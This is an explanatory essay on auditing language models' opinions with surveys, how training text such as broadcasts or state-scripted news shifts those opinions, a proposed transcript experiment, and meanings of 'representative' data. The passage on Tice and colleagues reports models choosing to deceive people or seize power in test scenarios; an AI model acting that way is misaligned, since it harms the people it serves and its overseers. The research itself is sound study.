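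An auditor can check for this by letting the model answer freely and sorting the answers afterwards, but the sorting adds its own errors. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the agreement between the sorting model and an expert was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also read the letter probabilities, which supported their main findings. da Silva and colleagues compared letter probabilities with full written answers and found that the two methods ranked models similarly, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.88 depending on the question. Forced choices therefore seem good enough for comparing models, but less reliable for describing the answers users get from a model. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to conversation.

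The way an auditor asks can matter more than the choice of model. Kambhatla and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 on a handful of OpinionQA questions. It scored 70.5% when they asked each question in five different wordings, 72.5% when they asked five times in the same words, and 91.7% when they asked it to state the percentages. Part of this difference comes from counting only five answers, since each option's share must then be a multiple of 20%. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) recommends dozens of samples.

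The language of a question can also change which answer a model prefers. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports a test of 18 questions, each asking for a choice between two values, in Korean and English. The preferred answer changed with the language on two questions for Claude Opus, five for Claude Fable 5 and six for GPT-5.4.

Models generally react to the design of a question differently from people, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note, citing *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023). The fact that wording also affects people's answers therefore doesn't fully defend the use of surveys on models. A stronger defence is that Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with other prompt formats. An auditor comparing two versions of a model can also ask both the same questions, in several wordings, and see whether the difference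 between them persists.

### Answers that collapse onto one option

Text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, but real groups rarely agree that much. If people's answers are split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% and the model gives all its probability to the second option, it scores 0.70, even though it has picked one of the two most popular answers. An auditor who looked only at the most common answer would miss this difference. Santurkar and colleagues warn that text-davinci-003 would then seem highly representative of Democrats.

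To detect a collapse, an auditor can divide the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, did this for twelve countries in the World Values Survey, giving each model descriptions of real respondents. The ratio for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was 1.22, meaning its answers varied more than people's. It fell to 0.59 after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers, and was about 0.60 after later stages. The share of respondents whose answers the model predicted correctly rose by only 0.9 percentage points after the first stage.

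*The One-Word Census* (2026) found that the variety of answers also fell most at this first stage for requests for a single word, which don't ask for opinions. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B already ranked the most popular answer first in 68% of categories. Training on examples did not raise that share and mostly made the model more likely to give the answer it already ranked first.

Ziaei tested the common reply that the variety is still there and auditors only need to sample more randomly, using two models trained further on survey answers. For the larger model, the more random setting changed just 3.7% of answers and left the distance from people's answers the same. That model was the most accurate in the study, but its answers for Nigerians had only 11% of the real spread, compared with 70% to 87% for Western countries. Defenders of survey tests can fairly respond that the tests revealed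 this collapse. The remedy is to report the spread next to the score and to use base models where available.

### Averages that hide groups

A model's average score can improve while its match with one group gets worse. Kambhatla and colleagues used a sample of human answers to correct the percentages that five models gave on a global health survey. The average score rose from 82.3% to 87.5%, and the score for Western Africa from 80.6% to 89.4%, but the score for Northern Europe fell from 86.2% to 84.1%. (With so few questions for each region, most of the regional changes could be due to chance.)

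Occhipinti and colleagues found the same pattern in a steering test. Telling post-trained models whom to answer as had almost no effect on average. Models told to answer as White people came slightly closer to White people's ratings, but their score for matching Black people's ratings fell by 0.033 when they were told to answer as Black people.

High scores for every group can also be misleading if the model gives them all roughly the same answer. Da Silva and colleagues grouped respondents to the World Values Survey by country, age, sex and other traits, and told the models which group to answer as. The median score was 0.83. Giving every group the overall average answer, which takes no knowledge of the groups, did at least as well in 157 of 164 tests. When they checked whether the models made the right groups similar or different, the median correlation was only 0.06.

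An auditor can guard against these problems by publishing every group's score before and after a change, with margins of error, alongside the score from giving everyone the average answer. Santurkar and colleagues published scores for each group, and they describe OpinionQA as a probe for finding failures, not a benchmark for developers to maximise. Much of this criticism therefore applies to people who reduce the method to a single number.

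### Why older people's scores don't settle the question

Older Americans mostly prefer to watch the news, and they are also among the groups whose opinions the models tested on OpinionQA matched worst. We would expect this if text-heavy training data left out views that people express mainly in speech. The base models' poor scores fit this explanation especially well, because those models had not been tuned on the ratings of younger workers, which could also have caused the mismatch.

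But any model that answers nearly at random would score low on matching people over 65, whatever its training data contained, because their answers are lopsided. Older people may also publish less in every medium.

People with less schooling don't fit the hypothesis. They also tend to prefer television to news websites, yet Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' opinions were closest to those of people with lower incomes and less education. If missing speech were the main cause of poor scores, the models should have matched these people poorly too. The evidence on age is also mixed. In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, most base models came closest to the ratings of the oldest group, aged 60 to 69, and most post-trained models to those of the youngest. This suggests that the poor match with older people depends on the questions. It doesn't overturn OpinionQA's result, because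 rating the politeness of an email is a different task from answering a poll, and the 60 to 69 group only partly overlaps with people aged 65 and over.

A more direct test would compare how well base models match the opinions of people of the same age and education who differ in whether they watch or read. If the models matched the readers better, even after adjusting for the score random answers would get, missing speech would be a more likely explanation. Pew polls a standing panel, so it may be able to link its members' media habits to their opinions. Even a clear gap would not prove that transcripts could close it. Researchers can test that only by changing the training text, as some have done by adapting models to broadcasts.

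## Testing how transcripts change those opinions

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model on podcasts, video or other transcribed speech and then measured its opinions. The closest experiment dates from 2023 and used news broadcasts. Other researchers have shown that a model's opinions can change with the source of its training text, but they used written sources.

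### A model trained on a week of news

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict how a news outlet's audience would answer a poll. They started with BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in missing words. Google had trained BERT only on Wikipedia and books, which made it easier to attribute any change in its answers to the news the researchers added.

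The researchers made many versions of BERT, each trained further on one week of coronavirus coverage from one outlet. The web articles came from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and NPR, the American public radio network. The broadcast transcripts came from CNN and Fox News television and NPR radio. A week of web coverage averaged 12,564 sentences across 384 articles, and a week of broadcasts averaged 12,698 sentences across 62 transcripts, so the amounts of text were nearly equal.

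The questions came from four Pew surveys about COVID-19 in March, April and June 2020, which also recorded each person's main source of news. Chu and colleagues turned each question into a sentence with a blank. A question about closing businesses became a statement that closing them was "necessary" or "unnecessary" to deal with the outbreak. They scored each answer by how much more probable the news had made it:

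*score = probability of the answer and its synonyms after training on the news ÷ probability of the answer before*

Before it was trained on any news, BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 0.188. If a version trained on a week of CNN gave "necessary", "required" and similar words a combined probability of 0.282 (an invented figure), the score would be 0.282 / 0.188 = 1.5.

With 32 questions, two answers to each and four audiences, they had 256 scores to compare with the percentage of each audience that chose each answer.

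| Model | Correlation with audiences' answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without the news | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.39 |
| Simple word-sequence model trained on the news | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.35 |
| BERT trained on the news, counting only the exact answer | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| BERT trained on the news, counting synonyms | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.55 |

Training on the news improved the match, but only when the score included synonyms. The result held up fairly well when Chu and colleagues reworded the questions. The correlation was 0.50 when they replaced words with similar ones and 0.41 when they translated the questions into Dutch and back.

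The effects were similar whether the news came from the web, television or radio. Versions trained on NPR's radio transcripts had a correlation of 0.49 with the answers of NPR's audience. Versions trained on web articles matched New York Times readers (0.54) better than Fox's audience (0.38), but the intervals overlap heavily (0.33 to 0.70 for the Times and 0.14 to 0.58 for Fox), so the difference could be due to chance. Chu and colleagues point out that 59% of the Times group got their news mainly from the web, compared with 22% of the Fox group, so web articles may be a poor record of what Fox's audience sees and hears. If so, that would directly support the idea that written text misses people who prefer to watch.

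### Reading the correlation

A model can raise its correlation over all 256 answers by learning which answers are popular with everybody or by learning how the audiences differ. Suppose 90% of Times readers and 70% of Fox viewers call the outbreak a major threat. A model that gives "major" the same high score for both outlets will correlate well with the polls, even if it has learned nothing about how the two audiences differ.

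Researchers could separate the two by comparing each version with other outlets' audiences as well as its own. A version trained on Fox should match Fox viewers better than it matches Times readers. Chu and colleagues describe a similar result on one question. The Fox version rated "minor threat" higher than the CNN version did, and among the most similar sentences in the training text, more of those from Fox played down the danger.

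They also tested whether the scores still predicted answers after allowing for each audience's age, education, race and sex, and for the share of it that followed coronavirus news very closely. The score alone explained 27% of the variation in answers, and all of these together explained 33%. In the fuller analysis only one term was statistically significant, the score multiplied by attention to the news. The estimated effect of the score was:

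*effect of score = −0.204 + 0.523 × share of the audience following the news very closely*

The effect is zero when 39% of the audience follows the news very closely, and 0.11 when 60% does. The scores therefore predicted the answers of attentive audiences best, as we would expect if people got these opinions from the news.

The demographic controls are weaker than they look. Each question adds two rows to the analysis, one for each answer, and the audience's average age and education are the same in both. When a question has only two options, the percentages add up to about 100 in every audience. Controlling for the age of Fox's viewers therefore can't account for why one answer is more popular than the other, even if age is the real reason.

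The second half of the study was less successful. Chu and colleagues trained versions of BERT on a month of economic news at a time and compared them with 24 months of the University of Michigan's consumer confidence surveys. The overall correlation was only 0.10, but it varied with the kind of question.

| Question about | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The economy in the past | 0.38 |
| The economy in the future | 0.26 |
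| The person's own finances in the future | 0.13 |
| The person's own finances in the past | −0.27 |

People know how their own finances have changed without watching the news, so news coverage predicts these answers poorly. Broadcast transcripts might teach a model what people think about national affairs while giving it a misleading picture of their lives. This half of the study also can't separate the effects of media from those of demographics, because the Michigan surveys didn't ask where people got their news, and Chu and colleagues inferred it from their age, gender, region and education.

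The COVID-19 results are reasonable evidence that broadcast transcripts carry information about their audiences' opinions, and that a model can learn it from about as many sentences of transcript as of web articles. They don't show that speech has an effect of its own. Presenters read much of the news from a script, and an outlet's website and broadcasts probably share an editorial line, so similar results for the two are unsurprising. The training was also unrealistically concentrated. Each version of the model was trained for 20 passes over one week of coverage and nothing else, whereas YouTube transcripts make up less than half a percent of the Common Pile's training mix. Chu and colleagues say they did not measure causation.

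### Changing the source of written text

Experiments with written sources give a better idea of how easily new text changes a model's opinions. In an early experiment, described in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on six collections of text. Three came from news outlets and three from Reddit, and each set of three had one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing collection. They then gave the models the political compass test, which turns responses to 62 statements into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10.

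Training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models toward that side, but most of the shifts were small. The largest was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Reddit posts moved that score by 1.60 on average, compared with 0.64 for news articles. Reddit posts are more like conversation than news articles are, so podcasts might also move a model more than newspapers would. But the Reddit users and the journalists were different people who probably wrote about different things, and either difference could explain the gap.

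Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, dealt with this problem by matching their texts. They ran six studies of how the Chinese government's control of the media affects language models. In one, they continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set was newspaper articles that the government had scripted. The second was other articles from state-controlled media, similar to the first in topic, date and length. The third was ordinary web pages of similar length.

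The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave each copy the same post-training in English. They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining.

All three sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 of them, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 web pages answered yes. The one trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

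The second set of articles makes this experiment convincing. If Waight and colleagues had compared the scripted articles only with web pages, the difference could have come from training on more text about Chinese politics. Because the unscripted articles covered similar events, the government's wording and selection of facts are a much more likely cause. A test of speech also needs a comparison set that covers similar events.

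The effect may differ in size in ordinary pretraining. The model was trained on the Chinese articles last, and more recent training text tends to influence a model more. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't know how closely their method resembles commercial training.

They also found signs that broadcast wording reaches web corpora even when no one transcribes it for that purpose. They compared a large collection of web text with 89,793 transcripts of the nightly news on Chinese state television. Pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions overlapped with the transcripts more often than pages about football or the weather. Some of this overlap may come from newspapers and broadcasters using the same official text. Either way, a base model may already have learned much of what a set of transcripts would teach it.

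Comparing existing models is easier than training new ones but provides much weaker evidence. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated the positions expressed in training documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and compared them with the positions of models trained on those documents. The average correlation was 0.88. However, the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues note that their results don't show that changing the data would change the model.

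None of these studies held the content constant while changing the style, but some evidence suggests that style matters too. According to *Assert, don't describe* (2026), texts that passed judgement on the treatment of animals shifted a model's reasoning more than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios did. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that a model can acquire a belief from people's reactions to events. Talk shows are full of judgements and personal reactions, so their transcripts might change a model's opinions more per token than news reports would.

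### Designing the missing test

To isolate the effect of speech, researchers would continue training one base model on several kinds of text that differ as little as possible in everything else. The most useful speakers would be people who both talk and write about public affairs, such as columnists who host podcasts. With 200 of them and 20 hours of each person's own speech, the transcripts would come to:

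*200 speakers × 20 hours × 9,000 words an hour ÷ 0.75 words a token = 48 million tokens*

To match that, each person would need to have published 180,000 words, or 200 columns of 900 words. The researchers would then train four versions of the model.

| Version | Text added |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | The speakers' own words, with guests removed |
| Writing | The same people's columns and posts, matched by topic and month |
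| Rewritten | The same transcripts, turned into ordinary prose |
| Control | Text on subjects unrelated to the survey, such as gardening |

The researchers should correct the transcripts by hand, or speech recognition errors could be mistaken for an effect of speech. They should also use recordings and columns from after the base model's training cutoff, so that the model hasn't already been trained on them.

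The rewritten version is the hardest to get right. Suppose a host says, "I mean, you can't, I don't see how you close that hospital, not this year anyway." A language model might rewrite this as "The hospital should not close", which makes the host sound more certain and drops the qualification about this year. Readers should compare the opinions in a sample of passages before and after rewriting, without knowing which version is which.

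A classifier could extend this check to the whole collection. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) describes a small neural network trained to imitate a large model's ratings of how partisan television segments are. On 250 segments that trained people had also rated, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.92. The network was trained on broadcast transcripts, so anyone using it on columns or rewritten prose would have to test it on those first.

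Rewriting also shortens the text, because it removes repetitions and false starts. If 48 million tokens of talk become 36 million tokens of prose, it would be better to keep the same recordings in both versions and fill the gap with text from the control. Filling it with more podcasts would give the rewritten version more opinions than the transcripts.

All four versions should train on the new text mixed with ordinary pretraining data. If the new text were a tenth of the total, each version would train on 480 million tokens. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends such mixing so that a small specialised collection never dominates training at any point. Mixing would also make the test more like real pretraining than a run on transcripts alone.

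The researchers would then give every version the same survey and calculate each version's similarity score for each group. They could also ask the 200 speakers to take the survey. The speakers' responses would show whether the model's answers had moved towards theirs or towards those of groups that watch and listen a lot, such as people over 65.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows which versions should give similar answers under four simple explanations.

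| Explanation | Transcripts and writing | Transcripts and rewritten | Rewritten and writing | These three and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speakers' opinions matter, and the medium doesn't | Similar | Similar | Similar | Different |
| People express different opinions when they talk | Different | Similar | Different | Different |
| The wording of speech affects the model | Different | Different | Similar | Different |
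| The added text is too little to matter | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |

Without the rewritten version, researchers couldn't tell the second explanation, that people are franker when they talk, from the third, that the wording matters. A developer could clean up transcripts freely and still get the benefit if the second is right, but would lose some of the effect if the third is.

Both could be true, in which case all three versions would differ. The control is necessary because further training can change a model's answers whatever the text is about. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, even training on ordinary web pages made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government.

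People with both a column and a podcast are unusual, so the results might not apply to people who call phone-in shows or never write. Researchers could train a fifth version on transcripts of such people, taken from phone-in shows or oral histories. Without writing by the same people to compare, they couldn't tell whether a change came from the medium or the speakers. That might not matter to a developer who only wants to know what adding those transcripts would do.

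### How small a difference the test could detect

The differences between versions may be small, so the researchers should work out the likely error before they start. For each question, they would subtract one version's similarity score from another's and then average the results. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 from question to question. With 500 independent questions, the standard error of the average is:

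*0.10 ÷ √500 = 0.0045*

The 95% interval would then be about 0.009 on either side.

Survey questions are rarely independent, though. A model that moves to the right on one question about guns will probably do so on the next. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of:

*1 + (questions per topic − 1) × correlation within a topic*

If the 500 questions cover 25 topics with 20 questions each, and the correlation within a topic is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The standard error rises to 0.0098, the same as for about 104 independent questions. Covering 50 topics with 10 questions each would lower it to 0.0075 with the same number of questions.

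Training adds noise of its own. Software uses a starting number called a seed to make random choices, such as the order of the documents, and two runs on the same text with different seeds will give slightly different opinions. If the difference between two versions varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.01, then five seeds give a standard error of 0.01 ÷ √5 = 0.0045. Combining this with the error from 25 topics gives:

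*√(0.0098² + 0.0045²) = 0.0108*

The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.03. On a four-option question, that equals moving 9% of the answers by one step. The gap between the lowest and highest income groups in OpinionQA's results for davinci was 0.024, so the test would often miss an effect of that size. If the test found no difference between transcripts and writing, the researchers could rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

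These figures are for one comparison. OpinionQA has 60 groups, and comparing each pair among transcripts, writing and rewritten text for every group makes 180 comparisons. About nine would be significant at the usual 5% level even if speech had no effect. The researchers should therefore name in advance the few groups that matter most, such as people over 65 and people without a degree.

### Cheaper versions of the test

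Four versions with five seeds each make 20 training runs, which would take a lot of compute if each one started from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 GPU-hours for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, so 20 such runs would take about 400,000 GPU-hours.

Continuing to train an existing base model takes far less compute than training a new one. Waight and colleagues chose a model that would fit on a single GPU, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. There is some evidence that late training is a fair substitute for training from the start. Tice and colleagues studied how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, and got most of the effect by adding the text only in the last 10% of base training.

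Very small models would take even less compute to train. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, studied models that learn from 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Training one takes around 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so 20 runs would take about 600 GPU-hours.

Trhlik and colleagues applied several methods for reducing bias to BERT and to two of these small models, and measured how each method changed the models' bias and command of language. The changes in BERT had a correlation of 0.98 with those in the small model that trained for less time, and 0.80 with those in the one that trained for much longer. Both figures are uncertain because the researchers tested only a handful of methods.

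In one of their experiments, adding copies of sentences with the genders swapped clearly reduced the model's bias. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates reduced it only slightly, but harmed the model's performance just as much. Without this control, they couldn't have told how much of each change came from the extra text alone.

Small models would be useful for finding faults in the design, such as rewriting that changes the speakers' opinions, but they are less suitable for the final result. Trhlik and colleagues measured bias by whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to others, which is easier for a small model than answering a poll. Researchers might need to use fill-in-the-blank questions instead, like those of Chu and colleagues. The standard training text for these models also includes speech to children and subtitles, so the control would contain some speech too.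 48 million tokens of podcasts would equal more than a third of that text, a far larger share than any developer is likely to use.

### Measuring again after post-training

Most people use assistants, not base models, so an effect that disappears in post-training would matter little to them. The researchers should give all 20 trained models the same post-training and repeat the survey. Evidence from other subjects suggests that part of any difference would remain, depending on what the post-training covers.

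The best evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on the same web text with different additions. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations, while about 1% of another's described AI systems behaving badly. They then gave the models scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving people or seizing power.

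The base model with no additions chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the one with the good examples did so 9% of the time. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the figures were 34% and 9%. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 25.

The bad examples raised the rate of harmful choices in the base model to 51%, but after post-training that model chose harmful actions less often than the one with no additions. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Researchers therefore can't assume that a difference between two base models will be in the same direction in the assistants built from them.

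The effect of Chinese state media also persisted after post-training, which Waight and colleagues completed before questioning their models. But that training was in English and the questions were in Chinese, so it probably did little to counter what the models had learned about Chinese politics.

Post-training that deals directly with political questions can change a model's answers quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base models on example conversations and tracked the models' positions on 11 topics. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the neutral share hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15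 points.

The next stage, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually had less effect, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining, so they can't say how much of its influence remained.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training can undo an opinion a model already holds. Using 200 OpinionQA questions on which the most common answer differs between Democrats and Republicans, they trained 11 copies of a Llama model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. They then trained each copy again on a new mixture.

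A second round of ordinary examples, split roughly evenly between the parties, brought every copy back to the middle, however partisan it had been. Training on preferred and rejected answers was much less effective, and with an even split it left the copies close to where they had started. But Liu and colleagues gave the models their first opinions in post-training, and opinions from pretraining may last longer. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites 2025 research that found behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove later.

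An assistant that shares its base model's opinions may have kept them from pretraining or learned them again in post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3, an open model, leans the same way on policy issues at every stage of its training. But its post-training data leans that way too, with left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones by more than four to one, compared with less than two to one in the pretraining data.

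The researchers should therefore try two kinds of post-training, one that includes conversations about politics and one that leaves them out. If the effect of transcripts persists only when those conversations are left out, a developer's choice of example conversations matters more than its choice of podcasts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) studies how the last part of pretraining affects a model's response to later training, so the researchers have reason to keep everything else about the two runs identical.

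The second survey would also need to be more precise than the first. If 70% of a difference of 0.03 remained, as in the experiment with good examples, the researchers would need to detect a difference of 0.021. With a standard error of 0.0108, they would have only about an even chance of doing so.

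## Deciding what a training mix should represent

Suppose researchers run that test and find that transcripts move a model's answers closer to those of people over 65 and further from those of people under 30. The developer still has to decide whether this is an improvement, which depends on whom or what the training mix should represent. The word "representative" has several meanings that lead to different corpora, so asking for representative data doesn't settle the question.

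### What "representative" can mean

Starting in 1979, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published a catalogue of the meanings people give the phrase "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) explains six of them. The examples below are invented and concern a corpus of radio transcripts.

| Meaning | Example |
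|---|---|
| Praise without evidence | The developer calls the corpus representative and gives no reason |
| Absence of selective forces | Every speaker had the same chance of being in the corpus |
| Miniature | Each group has the same share of the corpus as of the population |
| Typical or ideal case | A few callers stand for callers in general |
| Coverage | The corpus has some speech from every relevant group |
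| A term to define later | The developer goes on to explain how they chose the stations |

A miniature and a corpus with good coverage can contain very different amounts of a group's speech. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a miniature of 1,000 hours has 10 hours of its speech. A developer who thinks a model needs 100 hours to learn how the group talks would have to include ten times its share. Dataset makers more often have coverage in mind. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked at 108 papers that introduced datasets at a machine-learning conference in 2021. They found that 66 appealed to coverage and 15 to the idea of a miniature, while 10 just asserted that their data was representative.

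Miniatures also become impractical when the developer wants to match several traits. Six age bands, two sexes, four levels of schooling, five ethnic groups and 50 states make 12,000 combinations, but the Common Pile's YouTube transcripts come from only about 2,000 channels. *Sample representation in the social sciences* argues that a sample is representative if it is balanced on all relevant features, but someone still has to decide which features are relevant.

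Survey statisticians often prefer to judge a sample by whether everyone had the same chance of inclusion. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009) show in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* that collecting more data can make those chances less equal. In a Dutch survey from 1998, the response rate rose from 47.2% after one month of interviews to 59.7% after two. According to official registers, 15.0% of the people in the sample had a parent born abroad, but among those who responded the figure was 12.9% after the first month and 12.5% after the second. The extra interviews therefore made the respondents less like the full sample in this respect. Adding whichever podcasts are easiest to collect could likewise make a corpus less representative.

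Schouten and colleagues measure this kind of representativeness with an index:

*index = 1 − 2 × standard deviation of people's chances of responding*

The index equals 1 when everyone has the same chance of being included, but it would be misleading for training data because so few people publish anything. Suppose one in 500 members of group A has words in a corpus, and one in 5,000 members of an equally large group B. The standard deviation of their chances is 0.0009 and the index is 0.998, which looks nearly perfect even though A's members are ten times as likely to be included. The representation ratio is the better measure here, because group B's would be 0.18 if everyone in the corpus supplied the same number of words.

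"Representative" also has a political meaning, older than the statistical one. Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace both in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. In statistics, the question is usually whether a sample supports accurate conclusions about a population. In politics, it is whether some people can legitimately stand for others, which may require them to resemble those people, have their permission, or represent them well.

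One of their examples applies well to talk radio. In the 1860s, the US Department of Agriculture began collecting crop estimates from volunteers, whom it valued for their good judgement. The volunteers reported on their neighbours' farms as well as their own, so it didn't matter that they were unlike the average farmer. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, farmers began reporting only on their own farms, so how typical they were began to matter. A host who says that listeners are furious about the hospital is reporting on other people, as the volunteers did, while a caller who says "I'm furious" is reporting only on themselves. A developer who adds the host's words to represent the audience is trusting the host's judgement, and should want to know how good it is.

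Chasalow and Levy also warn that calling data "representative" gives it authority it may not deserve. In the 1930s and 1940s, George Gallup promoted opinion polls as a way to restore the "voice of the common man". But the polls also served businesses and political parties, and the early ones probably included too few women, Black people and people on low incomes. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" usually needs further explanation. A developer should at least say which population the data represents and in what respect.

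Linguists who build text collections reached a similar conclusion decades ago. In a 1993 paper reprinted in the teaching unit *Corpus representativeness and balance*, Douglas Biber argues that nobody can judge a corpus without first defining the population it samples. For a collection of British writing from 1961, the compilers could choose books from a national bibliography, but Biber points out that no such catalogue exists for speech.

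### One host and 5,000 bloggers

A developer could give equal weight to each person, give equal weight to each public word, weight words by the size of their audience, guarantee every group a minimum share, or ignore groups and choose text only for the knowledge and skill it teaches.

To see how much the first three rules differ, suppose a radio host speaks a million words a year to 5 million listeners, and 5,000 bloggers write 800 words a year each for 100 readers apiece. The ratios of bloggers to host are:

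*by person: 5,000 to 1*

*by word: 5,000 × 800 = 4 million, to 1 million = 4 to 1*

*by audience: 5,000 × 100 = 500,000, to 5 million = 1 to 10*

The table shows what each rule would put in a training mix of 5 million words.

| Rule | Words from the host | Words from each blogger | Host's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02% |
| Each word equally | 1,000,000 | 800 | 20% |
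| By audience | 4,545,000 | 91 | 91% |

If a training mix weights each person equally, the developer keeps less than seven minutes of the host's talk for the whole year and repeats some of each blogger's text. Weighting people by audience instead means repeating the host's words about four and a half times and keeping a paragraph from each blogger.

**Each person equally.** This rule is appealing because it is democratic. Elections and opinion polls count people, and someone who talks for a living has no better claim to be heard than anyone else. But most people publish nothing. The 5,000 to 1 ratio covers only those who write or broadcast, who are less than 0.1% of the people in the example when listeners and readers are included. A developer could poll the listeners and weight the text to match their answers, but this would work only for the questions in the poll and closely related opinions.

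**Counting each word equally** requires no information about the people who produced the text, so it is the only one of the three rules that anyone could apply to a whole web corpus today. It also gives an accurate record of what people have said in public. But it gives more weight to people who say more. The host counts for as much as 1,250 bloggers, and would count for twice as much on a show twice as long, even with no more supporters.

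**By audience.** The same teaching unit reprints a 1992 paper by Sue Atkins, Jeremy Clear and Nicholas Ostler, who distinguish the language people produce from the language they receive. If a model should reflect what people hear and read, each source should count in proportion to its audience. This rule would also increase the share of speech the most, since popular broadcasts reach so many people. However, Atkins and her colleagues note that it "assigns tremendous weight to a tiny proportion of the writers and speakers". It also counts listeners as agreeing with what they hear. If 40% of the host's listeners want the hospital to close and the host wants to save it, 2 million people are counted towards a view they reject.

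Audience is also hard to define. The 1 to 10 ratio counts the people reached. Counting each word once for every person it could have reached gives the bloggers 400 million and the host 5 trillion, a ratio of 1 to 12,500. That assumes every listener hears every word. If the average listener hears 2% of the show, or about two hours a year, the ratio is 1 to 250. To choose between these ratios, developers would need detailed audience figures, which aren't public for most podcasts and blogs.

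The amount of text a model needs to learn how a group talks and argues probably doesn't depend much on the group's size, so a proportional mix can leave small groups with too little. Setting a minimum amount of text for every group fixes this without requiring the developer to get everyone's share exactly right. But somebody has to decide which groups qualify. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a club tries to set up a congress of the whole world. One delegate could represent cattlemen, Uruguayans, or men with red beards, and the members find no end to the list of groups.

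Coverage can also be misleading when a developer reduces it to one number. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest entropy, which is highest when all groups have equal shares:

*entropy = −(sum of each group's share × the logarithm of that share)*

A training mix split 80%, 15% and 5% among three groups has 56% of the maximum entropy. A split of 50%, 50% and 0% has 63%, so it scores better even though it leaves out a group entirely. Reporting the smallest group's share would avoid this. Any minimum set for a group should apply to the number of speakers as well as tokens, because otherwise one couple who talk a lot could meet it for everyone their age.

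**A developer could choose a mix only for knowledge and skill, and address opinions in post-training.** Most people use a language model to get things done, and it is far easier to measure whether a mix improves performance at mathematics or medicine than whether it is fair to retired people. But a mix chosen for test scores still contains opinions, in proportions that nobody chose. For example, the WebOrganizer mix tuned for two tests had almost no transcripts, and so gave little weight to spoken views.

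Under any of these rules, a developer also has to account for the age of the text. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s used past death rates to justify paying Black customers only two-thirds of the standard benefit. Campaigners replied that figures from the time of slavery couldn't represent a free future, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed. Old web pages may accurately record opinions that many of their writers no longer hold. A developer who wants to represent people's views today would have to give recent text more weight. One who thinks some past views did harm may not want to represent them proportionally.

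### What each kind of pluralism needs

A developer can start by asking how the finished model should answer questions on which people disagree, rather than starting with the corpus. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

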